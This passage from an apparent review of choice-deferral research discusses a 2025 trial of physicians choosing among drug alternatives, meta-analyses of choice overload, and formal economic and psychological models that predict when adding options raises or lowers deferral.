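The interval in the last row assumes that a physician's two answers contain no more information than one. Even on that conservative assumption, deferral clearly fell. Altinger and colleagues report the result as an odds ratio. The odds of choosing an alternative were 176 to 224 in the first group and 251 to 153 in the second, or 2.09 times as high in the second. Their main model, which accounts for the paired answers and for differences between the cases, gives an odds ratio of 1.90, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.09 to 3.30.

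Listing more than two alternatives made no clear difference. In the back pain case, 55.2 per cent of physicians chose an NSAID when the alert listed two alternatives, 58.8 per cent when it listed three and 55.2 per cent when it listed four. Altinger and colleagues also give combined figures for both cases. The decline in these figures, from about 65 to 59 to 55 per cent, is misleading because only the figure for two alternatives includes the hip case, in which physicians prescribed more readily.

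Women made up 58 per cent of the physicians who saw one alternative and 41 per cent of the other group, a gap that proper randomisation would produce less than once in a thousand trials. This imbalance cannot explain the main result by itself. Even if every man had chosen an alternative and every woman had kept the current plan, it would have created a difference of only 17 points, slightly less than the 18 observed. But an imbalance this large is a reason to repeat the trial.

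Altinger and colleagues say they preregistered the trial, meaning that they recorded their plans beforehand. The trial's entry in an Australian and New Zealand registry, ANZCTR's *Effect of Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives on Decision-Making in Primary Care Physicians* (2025), dates from more than a year after the physicians answered, but it cites a separate preregistration on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers post study plans.

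### A misquoted figure and a possible pattern

The article on the 2025 trial misquotes the Ontario results. Its discussion states that 47 per cent of the physicians chose an alternative when they had one drug to consider, and 28 per cent when they had two. Those are the shares who did *not* prescribe, with the two groups swapped. In fact, 72 per cent prescribed with one drug and 53 per cent with two, as Collins, one of the trial's co-authors, correctly reports on his blog. The mistake leaves the 19-point gap and its direction unchanged, but it makes the single drug look much less popular than it was.

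The effect of adding an option may depend on how appealing the first option is, so the single drug's popularity matters. The table shows deferral in each comparison between offering one drug and offering two.

| Study and case | Deferred with one drug | Deferred with two | Change, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir, hip | 28% | 47% | +19 | +8 to +30 |
| Roswarski and Murray, hip | 45.5% | 44% | −1.5 | −16 to +13 |
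| Altinger and colleagues, hip | 42.5% | 32% | −10 | −20 to −1 |
| Altinger and colleagues, back pain | 69.5% | 45% | −25 | −38 to −11 |

Deferral rose only in Ontario, where few physicians turned down the single drug, and it fell most in the back pain case, where most did. This resembles the pattern among students and online participants, but four comparisons are too few to establish the pattern, and chance again produces some of it. The studies also differ in country, decade and recruitment. The Ontario survey predates the trial by almost 30 years, and Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have since become more familiar with the recommended care for hip osteoarthritis.

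### Why more alternatives might reduce deferral

A defender of the original effect could object that the 2025 trial created too little decision conflict to test it. Altinger and colleagues chose NSAIDs with similar benefits, risks and dosing schedules, and told physicians to assume equal costs and no single right answer. A physician who regards two drugs as interchangeable can pick either without giving anything up. Being told that there was no single right answer may also have freed physicians from having to find a reason for their choice.

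This objection is a better defense of Tversky and Shafir's account than of Dhar's. On Dhar's account, adding an option this close in value should raise deferral even without a difficult trade-off, yet deferral fell. Low conflict also does not explain why the Ontario result went the other way, since the Ontario physicians too chose between two similar drugs.

Choices between interchangeable drugs are also hard to explain by value maximisation. A physician who values two NSAIDs equally and prefers oxycodone to one of them should prefer it to the other as well, so adding the second NSAID should change nothing. But adding it raised the share of physicians who switched by 25 points.

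Perhaps physicians did not see the drugs as equal. Altinger and colleagues argue that drawing them at random minimised the influence of individual preferences. Random selection does prevent one popular drug from appearing mainly in one group, but a longer list is still more likely to include a drug that a given physician likes. Suppose that the full list has six drugs, that 60 per cent of physicians would switch to an NSAID they liked, and that each of them likes three of the six. The share who switch is then

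60% × (1 − probability that none of the listed drugs is one they like)

The probability that physicians like none of the drugs on the alert is 1/2 with one drug, 1/5 with two, 1/20 with three and zero with four. The table compares the resulting shares with the actual ones.

| NSAIDs on the alert | Switched, in the example | Switched, in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 48% | 55.2% |
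| 3 | 57% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 60% | 55.2% |

The example's numbers are invented, but they show that ordinary preferences could produce both the large initial rise and the levelling off. Each of the last three groups had fewer than 70 physicians, so their percentages have a margin of error of about 12 points, and the example's percentages fall within that margin. If this explanation is right, physicians in the trial behaved as value maximisers would.

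Altinger and colleagues offer a different explanation, that physicians mentally sorted the options into NSAIDs and everything else. When an alert lists several NSAIDs and one opioid, physicians may read the list as a recommendation to use an NSAID. Layout can affect choices even when the options stay the same. In an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues that Altinger and colleagues cite, physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when those treatments were grouped on one line and each preferred treatment had its own line.

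Physicians' choices did not clearly keep shifting as the proportion of NSAIDs on the list rose from two in three to three in four and four in five. They should have if physicians simply followed that proportion, although a small further shift could have gone undetected. The recommendation may instead depend on whether the list offers more than one NSAID. Researchers could test this by giving every physician the same four NSAIDs, either on one line or on four. If the number of lines matters, physicians should switch more often with four lines.

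If the physicians had answered at random, the share would also have kept rising at three and four alternatives. It levelled off, although a few physicians may still have answered carelessly. Even if every physician had answered at random, going from one NSAID to two would have added only 17 points instead of 25.

### What written cases reveal about treatment

A written case, or vignette, gives every physician an identical patient, so researchers can change only the number of drugs, without risking harm to anyone. However, the physicians' answers do not commit them to anything. In the 2025 trial, they read about half a page per case with no time limit and did not have to discuss the decision with a patient in pain. In practice, physicians can also search for a drug that the alert leaves out, and may dismiss the alert without reading it. Redelmeier and Shafir noted that colleagues, patients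 and the medical literature often guide physicians before they decide.

Researchers have seldom linked biases in physicians' judgement to errors in treatment. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* summarises a review of 20 studies of physicians, only seven of which provided enough information to look for a link. Five of the seven found one, but for biases other than choice deferral, such as overconfidence and settling on a diagnosis too early.

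A change in deferral is also weak evidence about whether patients receive better care. Altinger and colleagues conclude that offering several alternatives may improve care, but they wrote the cases so that both keeping the current plan and changing it were reasonable. Fewer opioid prescriptions might well benefit patients with back pain, but in the hip case, adding a second NSAID after the first had little effect is less clearly an improvement.

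Extra options can also make professionals choose worse without making them defer, an effect that deferral rates alone would not show. In *Physician Trainees' Decision Making and Information Processing*, medical students and residents tried to find the cheapest of several prescription drug plans and succeeded 48 per cent of the time. Their odds of success were about ten times higher with three plans than with nine.

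Altinger and colleagues call for trials of real alerts. Such a trial could vary the number of drugs an alert lists and track what physicians prescribe, how much pain their patients report, and how many patients return for more opioids.

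## Field studies and meta-analyses of larger sets of options

Studies of choice overload examine what happens when a set grows from a few options to many. In the experiments collected in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010), the smaller set had seven options on average and the larger one had 34. None of the smaller sets had only one option, so these experiments can't show whether people defer more with two options than with one.

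Adding a second option and expanding a set that already has several could have opposite effects on deferral. Suppose 40 per cent of shoppers buy when a shop has one jam, 55 per cent when it has two or six, and 45 per cent when it has 24. Going from one jam to two reduces deferral, and going from six to 24 increases it. An experimenter who compared only one jam with 24 would find a small fall in deferral and miss both changes.

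People could also defer choosing from a large set for different reasons than they defer choosing between two options. Two encyclopedias require one comparison, but 24 jams can be paired in 276 ways, and even reading the labels takes time. A shopper might walk away from 24 jams to avoid the effort, even if they would have had no trouble choosing between two. But a large set is also more likely to contain something the shopper clearly prefers, which makes choosing easier.

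Regularity applies to large sets too, because adding 18 jams to six should not make anyone less likely to buy. The effort of considering more jams does not fully justify violating it, since a shopper with time for only six could look at any six and ignore the rest. This strategy works less well if the shop had picked its six best jams for the small display, because six taken at random from 24 would probably be worse.

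### Jams and chocolates

In the best-known study of choice overload, *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table of either six or 24 exotic jams in an upscale grocery store. Shoppers who approached received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. More shoppers approached the larger display, but only 3 per cent of them used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30 per cent of those who approached the smaller one.

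Most of the gap can't be due to the 24-jam display attracting more browsers with no intention of buying, though it may have done so. Even if that display drew twice as many people and all the extra ones were browsers, only about 6 per cent of the remaining people would have bought. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Scheibehenne and colleagues list 249 shoppers, and if half of them saw each display, the 27-point difference has a 95 per cent interval of about 18 to 36 points. The true interval may be wider, because everyone who came to the table at the same time saw the same display.

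The study tests regularity less directly than it appears to. The coupon was valid for any jam of the brand, so shoppers who tasted from the small display could presumably still buy a flavour that wasn't on it. If so, the display changed which jams people noticed and tasted, but not which ones they could buy.

Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose a chocolate from either six or 30. Those who chose from 30 were less satisfied with their choice, rating it 5.5 out of 7 compared with 6.3. Only 12 per cent of them accepted a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48 per cent of those who had chosen from six. The cash option makes this resemble the 1992 pen experiment, but these people had already chosen and tasted a chocolate. Those who turned down the box may therefore have been disappointed with the chocolates rather than unable to choose.

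Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 shoppers, about twice as many as in the original, and found almost no difference between six jams and 24. Greifeneder found no overload with exotic chocolates, and an attempt to produce it with jelly beans also failed. These studies differed from the originals in country and in small procedural details. If such differences eliminated a 27-point gap, shopkeepers elsewhere would have little reason to expect a similar gap in their own stores.

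### Retirement plans

Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (2004), in *How Much Choice Is Too Much?*, studied 401(k) plans, the retirement savings schemes that many US employers offer. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that employees were less likely to participate at companies that offered more options. An employee who doesn't join keeps the status quo and can still join later, so non-participation is a form of choice deferral.

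The study was observational, so the researchers did not decide which employees saw the longer menus. Companies that offer many options may differ from the others in wages, staff age or turnover. Suppose 80 per cent of employees participate at companies with low turnover and 60 per cent at companies with high turnover, whatever the length of the menu. If three-quarters of the companies with long menus have high turnover, but only a quarter of those with short menus do, participation will be 65 per cent with long menus and 75 per cent with short ones, even though menu length has no effect.

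Researchers can adjust for turnover if they have measured it, but not for differences they don't know about. Employers might also add options because few people have joined, rather than few people joining because there are many options. A correlation across companies can show that low participation and long menus occur together in decisions with real money at stake, but not that a company would enrol more people by shortening its menu. To test that, an employer would have to give new staff long or short menus at random.

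### An average close to zero

In their meta-analysis, Scheibehenne and colleagues statistically combined the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants in total. They excluded correlational studies. The experiments provided 63 comparisons of a smaller set of options with a larger one.

To put purchases and satisfaction ratings on the same scale, they divided each difference by its standard deviation, a measure of how much individual responses vary. The result is called d, and it is positive when the larger set had worse effects. In the jam study, the difference of 27 percentage points divided by a standard deviation of about 35 points gives a d of 0.77. Where about half of people buy, the standard deviation is 50 points, so a d of 0.1 means that 5 more people in every 100 leave without buying with the larger set.

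Their model treats the result of each comparison i as

dᵢ = D + uᵢ + eᵢ

where D is the average effect, uᵢ is how far the true effect in that comparison departs from the average, and eᵢ is chance error from the limited number of participants. They estimated D at 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.09 to 0.12. If half of people would buy from the small set, that is an average increase in non-purchase of 1 point, with an interval from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of 6.

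The true effects ranged well beyond this interval. Their standard deviation was about 0.35, so roughly two-thirds should lie between −0.33 and 0.37. On the same assumption about purchases, a larger set could reduce non-purchase by 16 points in one setting and increase it by 18 in another, and neither result would be unusual. Much of the spread came from a few experiments with large effects in both directions. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed near zero and most of the unexplained variation disappeared.

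Some of the variation had identifiable sources. People who knew the products well or had clear preferences beforehand did better with larger sets. Effects were about 0.27 higher in journal articles than in unpublished work, and later studies found less overload than earlier ones. Neither the number of options in the large set nor whether the choice was real or hypothetical made a clear difference.

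### When larger sets cause trouble

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and concluded that larger sets do cause overload under certain conditions. They identified four things that make it more likely:

- a complex set, such as one in which no option is clearly best
- a difficult task, such as choosing under time pressure
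- uncertainty about one's own preferences
- a stronger wish to save effort

Three earlier experiments illustrate how much such conditions can matter. The table gives the values of d that Scheibehenne and colleagues list for them.

| Products | Easier condition | Effect of larger set | Harder condition | Effect of larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | People had an ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 | They had none in mind | +0.72 |
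| Pencils | Descriptions gave one attribute | −0.12 | Descriptions gave six | +0.81 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | +0.08 | Time pressure | +1.21 |

The first row, from work by Chernev, shows why an average can mislead. The average of −0.36 and 0.72 is 0.18, which describes neither group. In a 2010 comment published alongside the earlier meta-analysis, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman objected to averaging over conditions in this way, calling it comparing apples with oranges.

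Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd answered in 2011, in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*. They pointed out that participants had no strong prior preferences or expertise in 58 of the 63 comparisons, so a few experts could not have cancelled out a large effect among everyone else. When they left out the comparisons that involved prior preferences, expertise or time pressure, the average effect was still only 0.04. Leaving out all their own studies as well raised it to 0.14, but the interval still included zero.

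Scheibehenne and colleagues asked whether a larger set usually does harm, and found that in past experiments it did not. Chernev and colleagues used overlapping evidence to ask when it does harm. They report that the overall effect becomes significant once the analysis takes the four conditions into account. But that effect depends on the mix of conditions the analysis assumes, and the mix in experiments may not resemble the mix in shops or workplaces.

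The meta-analyses agree that the number of options alone is a poor guide to whether people will choose. The four conditions are a better guide, but they were tested on data from the same literature that suggested them. Using them to predict the results of new experiments would be a stronger test. Scheibehenne and colleagues had looked for a condition that reliably produces overload and found none. Even a lack of prior preferences, which was common to most of the experiments they analyzed, did not reliably produce it.

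### Deferral separated from satisfaction

Both meta-analyses combine deferral with other outcomes, such as regret and satisfaction. Someone who buys a jam and later wishes they had picked another has not deferred. Researchers who measure satisfaction usually require every participant to choose, so no one in their experiments can defer.

Of the 63 comparisons that Scheibehenne and colleagues list, 29 measured satisfaction, six measured how much people consumed, and 28 measured whether people chose or how strongly they preferred their choice. Seven of those 28 came from two sets of studies that tested whether people would exchange an option they had already picked, which leaves 21 that bear on deferral. The weighted average effect in these 21, assuming the same variation in true effects as in the full set, is about 0.01, with an interval of −0.17 to 0.19. If half of people would otherwise buy,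 that means almost no change in the share who buy, give or take 9 percentage points.

The 21 comparisons include some of the strongest evidence for overload, among them the jam study and Iyengar and Lepper's offer of chocolates or money. Without those two, the average would be −0.09, which would suggest slightly less deferral with more options, though the interval would still include zero.

In *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, McShane and Böckenholt (2017) modelled how results cluster within papers and within groups of participants, and found that overload varied substantially across six outcome measures. Their finding casts doubt on the earlier conclusion by Chernev and colleagues, including Böckenholt, that satisfaction, regret, deferral and switching to another option are equally powerful measures of overload that researchers can use interchangeably.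 It is also a good reason not to treat a finding about regret as evidence about deferral.

Whether a longer list of options appears harmful can depend on which outcome is measured. In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) showed people either five or 40 charities and let them donate real money. The longer list increased donations by about 4 pence out of a possible £1.25 in each round, although the researchers had predicted a decrease. People who saw more charities were also more satisfied, but they tended to report more regret.

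The same experiment provides less evidence about deferral. Participants could choose "I will not donate on this occasion", but only 107 of 2,248 gave nothing in both rounds. All participants had donated at least £50 in the previous year, and those who preferred to keep the money could leave before they saw any charities. With so few people inclined to refuse, the result mainly concerns how much willing donors give.

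Other studies of giving that Yeganloo and colleagues review did look at whether people donate, and their results differ. Lindkvist and Luke tried 16 set sizes in 2022 and found no significant effect. White found in 2021 that people were least likely to donate when the set was intermediate in size. On an Indonesian donation platform, Hilmy and colleagues found in 2023 that donations were highest when donors saw three recipients, lower with eight and lower still with ten. Those recipients were individual people with photographs and stories, which take longer to read than a list of charities.

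### One to four products on Alibaba

The newest large estimate for actual purchases comes from *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 1.6 million consumers on an online shopping platform. Consumers saw one, two or more recommended products, and the chance of a purchase first rose and then fell as the number increased.

For two months in 2020, customers on a platform owned by the Chinese retailer Alibaba received a follow-up message if they asked a seller about a product but did not buy it within five minutes, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. The message showed that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones that an algorithm had picked. Customers were most likely to buy when the message showed two products, and less likely when it showed three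 or four.

The rise from one product to two is the opposite of what Tversky and Shafir found with CD players, but it matches the direction of most later replications. The fall after two is harder to reconcile with the 2025 trial with physicians, who switched drugs about as often with three or four alternatives as with two. Unlike a shopper, who can ignore a message, a physician has to do something about the patient.

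Customers had to click on a product before buying it, and a drop in clicking accounted for up to 64 per cent of the fall in purchases. Most of the loss therefore apparently came before customers had opened any product page. This fits a reluctance to start searching better than it fits indecision between two closely studied products. The researchers suggest that customers expected to regret a wrong choice and avoided the work of sorting through the options.

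The fall does not necessarily mean that people gave up shopping. The experiment counted only purchases from the recommended set, so a customer who saw four similar products, concluded that there were plenty more and bought one elsewhere would count as not buying. The sample was also so large that a difference could be statistically significant but too small to matter. For example, if 1 per cent of customers bought and each version reached 400,000 people, a difference of 0.05 percentage points would be significant.

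The drop after two products was larger for expensive items, and larger for electronics, beauty products and food than for clothing. Two may therefore be the best number for these messages, but not necessarily for a shop or a website. Customers had already shown interest in the product that was always listed first, so the additional products may have given them more to weigh for some purchases than for others.

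### Reasons people give for delay

Experiments like these record whether people bought, but seldom why they didn't. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that little is known about why participants in overload experiments sometimes decline to choose. They suggest longer studies in which people can defer the choice and return to it later.

Greenleaf and Lehmann (1995), in *Reasons for Substantial Delay in Consumer Decision Making*, surveyed consumers about why they delay purchases. A survey can reveal causes that an experiment with two imaginary products leaves out, such as a lack of time or money. It can't establish how much each cause matters, because people may overlook a real cause of delay, as participants in the study by Krijnen and colleagues overlooked the importance of the decision.

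In more recent polling by Morning Consult (2025), between 30 and 40 per cent of shoppers who had had difficulty making a purchase said that the main obstacle was having too many products to choose from. This figure excludes everyone who bought without difficulty, including people who found what they wanted more easily because the selection was wide. Many people who felt overwhelmed still made a purchase, without believing that they had found the best option.

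## Models that predict when deferral rises and when it falls

Two simple rules make opposite predictions about how adding an option affects deferral. Under an absolute rule, a person defers when no option is good enough, while under a relative rule, a person defers when no option is clearly better than the others. White, Hoffrage and Reisen (2015), in *Choice deferral can arise from absolute evaluation or relative comparison*, propose that people defer for both reasons, judging options against a standard in the first case and against each other in the second.

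Under an absolute rule, adding an option lowers deferral or leaves it unchanged, because the addition can't reduce the value of the best option available. Under a relative rule, adding a close rival raises deferral, because it takes away the first option's lead. White and colleagues combine the rules in a model with two thresholds, in which a person may defer because the options fail to meet one threshold or the other.

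Suppose people value each of two flats between 0 and 10, every value is equally likely, and a person's values for the two flats are unrelated. They take a flat only if it reaches a minimum value and, when two are available, is worth at least 2 points more than the other.

| Minimum value | Defer with one flat | Defer with two flats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 60% | 52% |

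People need the same lead in every row, yet adding the second flat raises deferral when they are easy to please and lowers it when they are demanding. In the experiments with students, online participants and physicians, deferral likewise tended to rise where few people turned down the single option and fall where many did. The crossing point would be higher than 40 per cent if people who disliked one flat usually disliked the other too, because the second flat would then win over fewer of them.

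The two thresholds can't explain why the students in Dhar's study deferred less when an inferior product appeared beside a good one. An inferior product doesn't improve the best option, and it can only reduce that option's lead.

### Support that builds up over time

Bhatia and Mullett model the decision as a process that can run out of time, an idea they take from earlier work by Jessup and colleagues. It works as follows:

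1. At each moment the person thinks about one attribute, such as rent. Attributes that the available options have a lot of come to mind more often.
2. Every option gains support according to how good it is on that attribute.
3. Support fades over time, and each option's support slightly suppresses that of its rivals.
4. The person takes the first option whose support reaches a threshold. If none gets there before a time limit, the person defers.

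In symbols, the support S for an option at time t is

S(t) = 0.8 × S(t − 1) − 0.01 × R(t − 1) + v + noise

where R is the total support for its rivals and v is its value on the attribute that the person is thinking about. The figures 0.8 and 0.01 are the usual settings in Bhatia and Mullett's simulations.

With these settings, the evenly matched options (7, 3) and (3, 7) led to deferral 85 per cent of the time. Deferral was lower, at 77 per cent, for a pair with the same average value but one clearly better option, and higher, at 97 per cent, for an evenly matched pair of poorer options. The model also reproduces the contrast between dominance and conflict. Deferral was 82 per cent when (7, 3) was paired with the dominated option (6.5, 2.5), and 92 per cent when it was paired with (2.5, 6.5), which is worth the same as the dominated option but requires a trade-off. These rates are far higher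 than in most experiments, but a slightly later time limit lowers the last two to 45 and 56 per cent.

Bhatia and Mullett show that the model reproduces eight published findings. Three of these concern how the chance to defer changes which option people pick. They come from work by Dhar and Simonson that Evangelidis's large replications only partly supported, so reproducing any of the three counts in the model's favour only if that finding is real.

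None of the eight findings concerns the step from one option to two, but the equations also apply to a single option. The table shows the effect of adding a competing option, (3, 7), or a dominated one, (6.5, 2.5), to (7, 3). Bhatia and Mullett report the 71, 85 and 82 per cent figures. The rest are approximations calculated from their equations, with time steps counted to match the published rates.

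| Version of the model | (7, 3) alone | Rival added | Dominated option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression, equal attention to both attributes | 86% | 71% | 86% |
| Usual settings | 77% | 85% | 82% |
| No suppression, attention follows the options closely | 51% | 71% | 48% |

In the top row, the rival does not slow the first option and gives the person another option they might support, so deferral can only fall, as regularity requires. In the bottom row, someone who sees (7, 3) alone spends 70 per cent of the time thinking about its strong attribute. Adding (3, 7) cuts that to 50 per cent. Similarly, a buyer who was happy with a cheap encyclopedia may start to worry about completeness on seeing a more complete one. The bottom-row version gives the same order as the 1992 experiment with CD players, in which students waited most often when offered a good rival and least often when offered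 an inferior one.

Bhatia and Mullett tested the time limit by asking 58 people to choose between popular films. Each person saw the same 100 pairs twice, once with a key for deferring and once without. When they could defer, they did so 23 per cent of the time, and more often if they had given the two films low or similar ratings.

People also deferred on the pairs that they were slow to decide. When they had to choose, they took an average of 2.58 seconds over pairs they had deferred on in the other round and 1.87 seconds over the rest. Almost any account in which people defer hard choices would predict this. The time people took to pick a film when they could have deferred is a better test. It was 1.52 seconds, but it should have been about 1.87 seconds if they had merely set the hard pairs aside. A time limit explains the difference, because it turns slow decisions into deferrals even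 for pairs that are usually easy. But people may also have been less careful when they didn't have to choose.

Other evidence on timing fits the model less well. *How People Choose to Defer* (2023), a poster on Su's research, reports that people who were willing to defer did so faster when the options were poor than when they were good. Poor options gain support slowly, so under a time limit people should keep considering them until the limit arrives. If the limit varies between decisions, people should defer faster when the options are good, because they would defer then only if the limit came early. Deferring quickly over poor options looks more like the result of an absolute rule.

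### The power logit

The power logit, Gerasimou's model of closeness in value, leaves time out and depends only on the relative strengths of the options:

ρ(a, A) = [û(a) / Σ û(b)]^p, with p > 1

Here ρ(a, A) is the probability of choosing option a from the set A, û is an option's strength, and the sum covers every option in A. The probability of deferral is one minus the total probability of choosing any option in A.

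With p = 2, people defer half the time between two equally strong options. If the strengths are 3 and 1, the probabilities of choosing them are (3/4)², or about 56 per cent, and (1/4)², or about 6 per cent, so deferral drops to 37.5 per cent. Gerasimou suggests thinking of this as a person looking at the options twice and taking one only if it comes out ahead both times. For example, a patient might listen to a doctor describe two treatments and then talk to people who have had them.

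Deferral can rise and then fall as a set grows. In Gerasimou's example, a person choosing between options of strength 10 and 0.1 defers 2 per cent of the time. Adding an option of strength 9.9 raises this to 50 per cent, and adding another of strength 100 lowers it to 29 per cent. For sellers, the model implies that weakening one of two equally strong products can reduce deferral more than strengthening it. Halving one product's strength lowers deferral from 50 to 44 per cent, while raising it by the same amount lowers deferral only to 48 per cent.

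The model predicts that everyone takes an option offered alone. Gerasimou interprets this as an assumption that each option is good enough on its own. Few experiments meet that condition. Many of Tversky and Shafir's students, and many of the physicians in the 2025 trial, turned down an option offered alone.

The formula is equivalent to a logit in which each option has weight û(a)^p and the weight of deferral grows as the choice becomes harder. Adding a constant k to the weight of deferral would let people turn down a single option. With p = 1.5 and options of strength 1, a person would defer with probability k/(1 + k) when offered one option and (0.83 + k)/(2.83 + k) when offered two. A second option would raise deferral if fewer than 45 per cent of people turned down the first when it was offered alone, and lower it if more did. The modified model behaves much like the one with two thresholds,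 but it loses Gerasimou's distinction between finding options hard to compare and finding them unacceptable.

### Inferring the reason from a pattern of choices

Someone who leaves a shop empty-handed may have been torn between the products, disliked them all or felt overwhelmed. Economists try to tell these reasons apart by observing what the same person does when offered different sets of products. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) presents a model for each reason.

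Three models of deferral predict different patterns in choice data. An undecided person cannot rank some pairs of options, and takes an option only if they consider it at least as good as every other option in the set. A person with high standards takes the best option if it beats a fixed minimum. An overloaded person takes the best option unless the set is too complex.

| What the data could show | Indecision | Undesirable options | Overload |
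|---|---|---|---|
| The person turns down some options even when each is offered alone | No | Yes | No |
| After deferring on a set, the person must defer on every smaller set drawn from it | No | Yes | No |
| After deferring on a set, the person must defer on every larger set that contains it | No | No | Yes |

Schelling bought neither encyclopedia, but he would have bought either one if it had been the only one available, so high standards don't explain why he left with nothing. He may have been unable to decide between them, or he may have found even two too many to deal with. Offering a third encyclopedia that was better than both would show which explanation was right, since an undecided buyer would take it and an overloaded one would still buy nothing.

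The same method separates indecision from indifference. Whenever an indifferent person is willing to take one of two options, they are also willing to take the other, whereas an undecided person never takes either when both are available.

Most experiments on adding an option asked each person about only one version of a choice, which is too little data for this kind of analysis. The models also assume that people always choose consistently, but people who see the same pair of gambles twice often choose differently the second time. None of the three models explains why adding an inferior option should reduce deferral, because such an option doesn't help someone who is undecided or demanding, and it can only add to the burden on someone who is overloaded.

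### Experiments in which deferring costs money

Applying these models requires many choices from each person, preferably with something at stake. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, offered people at the University of St Andrews all 26 possible sets of two to five headsets drawn from the same five. Some had to choose from every set, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one set at random for each participant and asked for a final choice from it. One participant in four received the headset they chose.

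Winners who had deferred on the drawn set lost £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second. Those who had chosen a headset and then switched to another lost £4 or £6. Deferring could be a cheap way to wait for information in the first experiment, where participants could try on the headsets before their final choice, but not in the second, where they learned nothing new.

In a 2020 working version of the article, 35 per cent of the participants who could defer did so at least once, and this group deferred on about 12 of the 26 sets. The rates in the two experiments did not differ significantly, which suggests that people were not deferring mainly to try on the headsets. However, each deferral in the second experiment cost only about half a penny on average, because a participant had a 1 in 26 chance of facing a given set again and a 1 in 4 chance of winning. Someone who expected to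 know their preferences better after seeing all the sets could easily have thought that worth paying.

People who could defer were also more consistent when they did choose. About 71 per cent of them never contradicted an earlier choice, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose every time. Part of this difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Adjusting for that reduces the gap on the researchers' measure of consistency from 14 points to about 6.

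For more than 80 per cent of the people who deferred, the model of indecision fitted better than standard value maximisation. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because value maximisation is the special case of the indecision model in which a person can rank every pair. The indecision model can therefore never fit worse, and it fits better whenever deferrals coincide with pairs that a person might be unable to rank.

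The first experiment also included sets with a single headset. Deferring on one of these made no sense financially, because the participant would have to take that headset in the end anyway, but 58 people did it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, which removed about two-fifths of the people who could defer and left 86. Some of the 58 may have misunderstood the task, but others may have deferred to show that they disliked the headset. In both the power logit and the model of indecision, nobody turns down a single option, so the exclusions removed the people who most clearly violated that assumption.

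Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, used lotteries with prizes of up to 24 euros or pounds. Their 308 participants in Britain and Germany saw each of 15 sets of two to four lotteries five times. The researchers drew a set for payment, and anyone who had deferred on it had to choose at the end and pay a fee of 0.50. People deferred on only 2 per cent of decisions overall, but much more often on two pairs in which neither lottery was clearly better.

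| Lotteries on offer | Deferred |
|---|---|
| First hard pair | 3.8% |
| First hard pair and one generally better lottery | 1.4% |
| Second hard pair | 12.5% |
| Second hard pair and two generally better lotteries | 0.8% |

Adding better lotteries to a hard pair made people much less likely to defer. This result fits indecision and contradicts a simple form of overload, in which larger sets are always harder to choose from. An absolute rule could also explain the result, because the added lotteries were more valuable than the original pair. All the sets contained at least two lotteries, so the study doesn't show what happens when a second option is added to a single one.

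The second hard pair offered the same prizes as the first at half the odds. Halving the odds halves the difference in value between the lotteries, so people who choose only when one option is better by a fixed amount should defer more. People did defer more. The power logit predicts no change if strength is proportional to expected value, because it depends only on the ratio of the options' strengths. But the second pair also had awkward odds, such as a 62.5 per cent chance of winning nothing, and lower expected winnings, so some people may have deferred to avoid the arithmetic.

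Participants became faster and more consistent with practice, but not more willing to choose. About 15 per cent deferred at least once in each of the five rounds. Twenty people deferred on the second hard pair all five times they saw it. If they were deferring because they had not yet discovered which lottery they preferred, seeing the pair repeatedly did not resolve this.

### A test that would separate the models

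A model must allow deferral to move in either direction to fit both the increases found in 1992 and the decreases found in later studies, including many of the replications in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*. An absolute rule can't explain the increases, and the power logit in its published form can't explain the decreases. The model with two thresholds can produce both, and so can Bhatia and Mullett's. But being able to produce either result after the fact doesn't explain why a particular study found one and not the other.

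The models disagree about how the effect of a rival depends on the appeal of the options. A model with two thresholds predicts that a rival raises deferral when the options are attractive and lowers it when they are not. The version of Bhatia and Mullett's model in which attention follows the options closely predicts the reverse. If both options are 10 per cent worse than (7, 3) and (3, 7), deferral rises from roughly 82 per cent with one option to 95 per cent with two. If both are 20 per cent better, it falls from about 10 per cent to almost zero. An excellent option gains support whichever attribute the person thinks about, so adding a second helps prevent deferral when the person dwells on the first one's weak attribute. A mediocre option is chosen only if the person keeps thinking about its strong attribute, and a rival makes that less likely.

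The test suggested earlier, in which an experimenter varies the price of both products in a pair, would therefore also separate these models.

| Model | Effect of a rival at a low price | Effect of a rival at a high price |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | Deferral falls or stays the same | Deferral falls or stays the same |
| Power logit | Deferral rises | Deferral rises |
| Two thresholds | Deferral rises | Deferral falls |
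| Attention follows the options | Deferral falls | Deferral rises |

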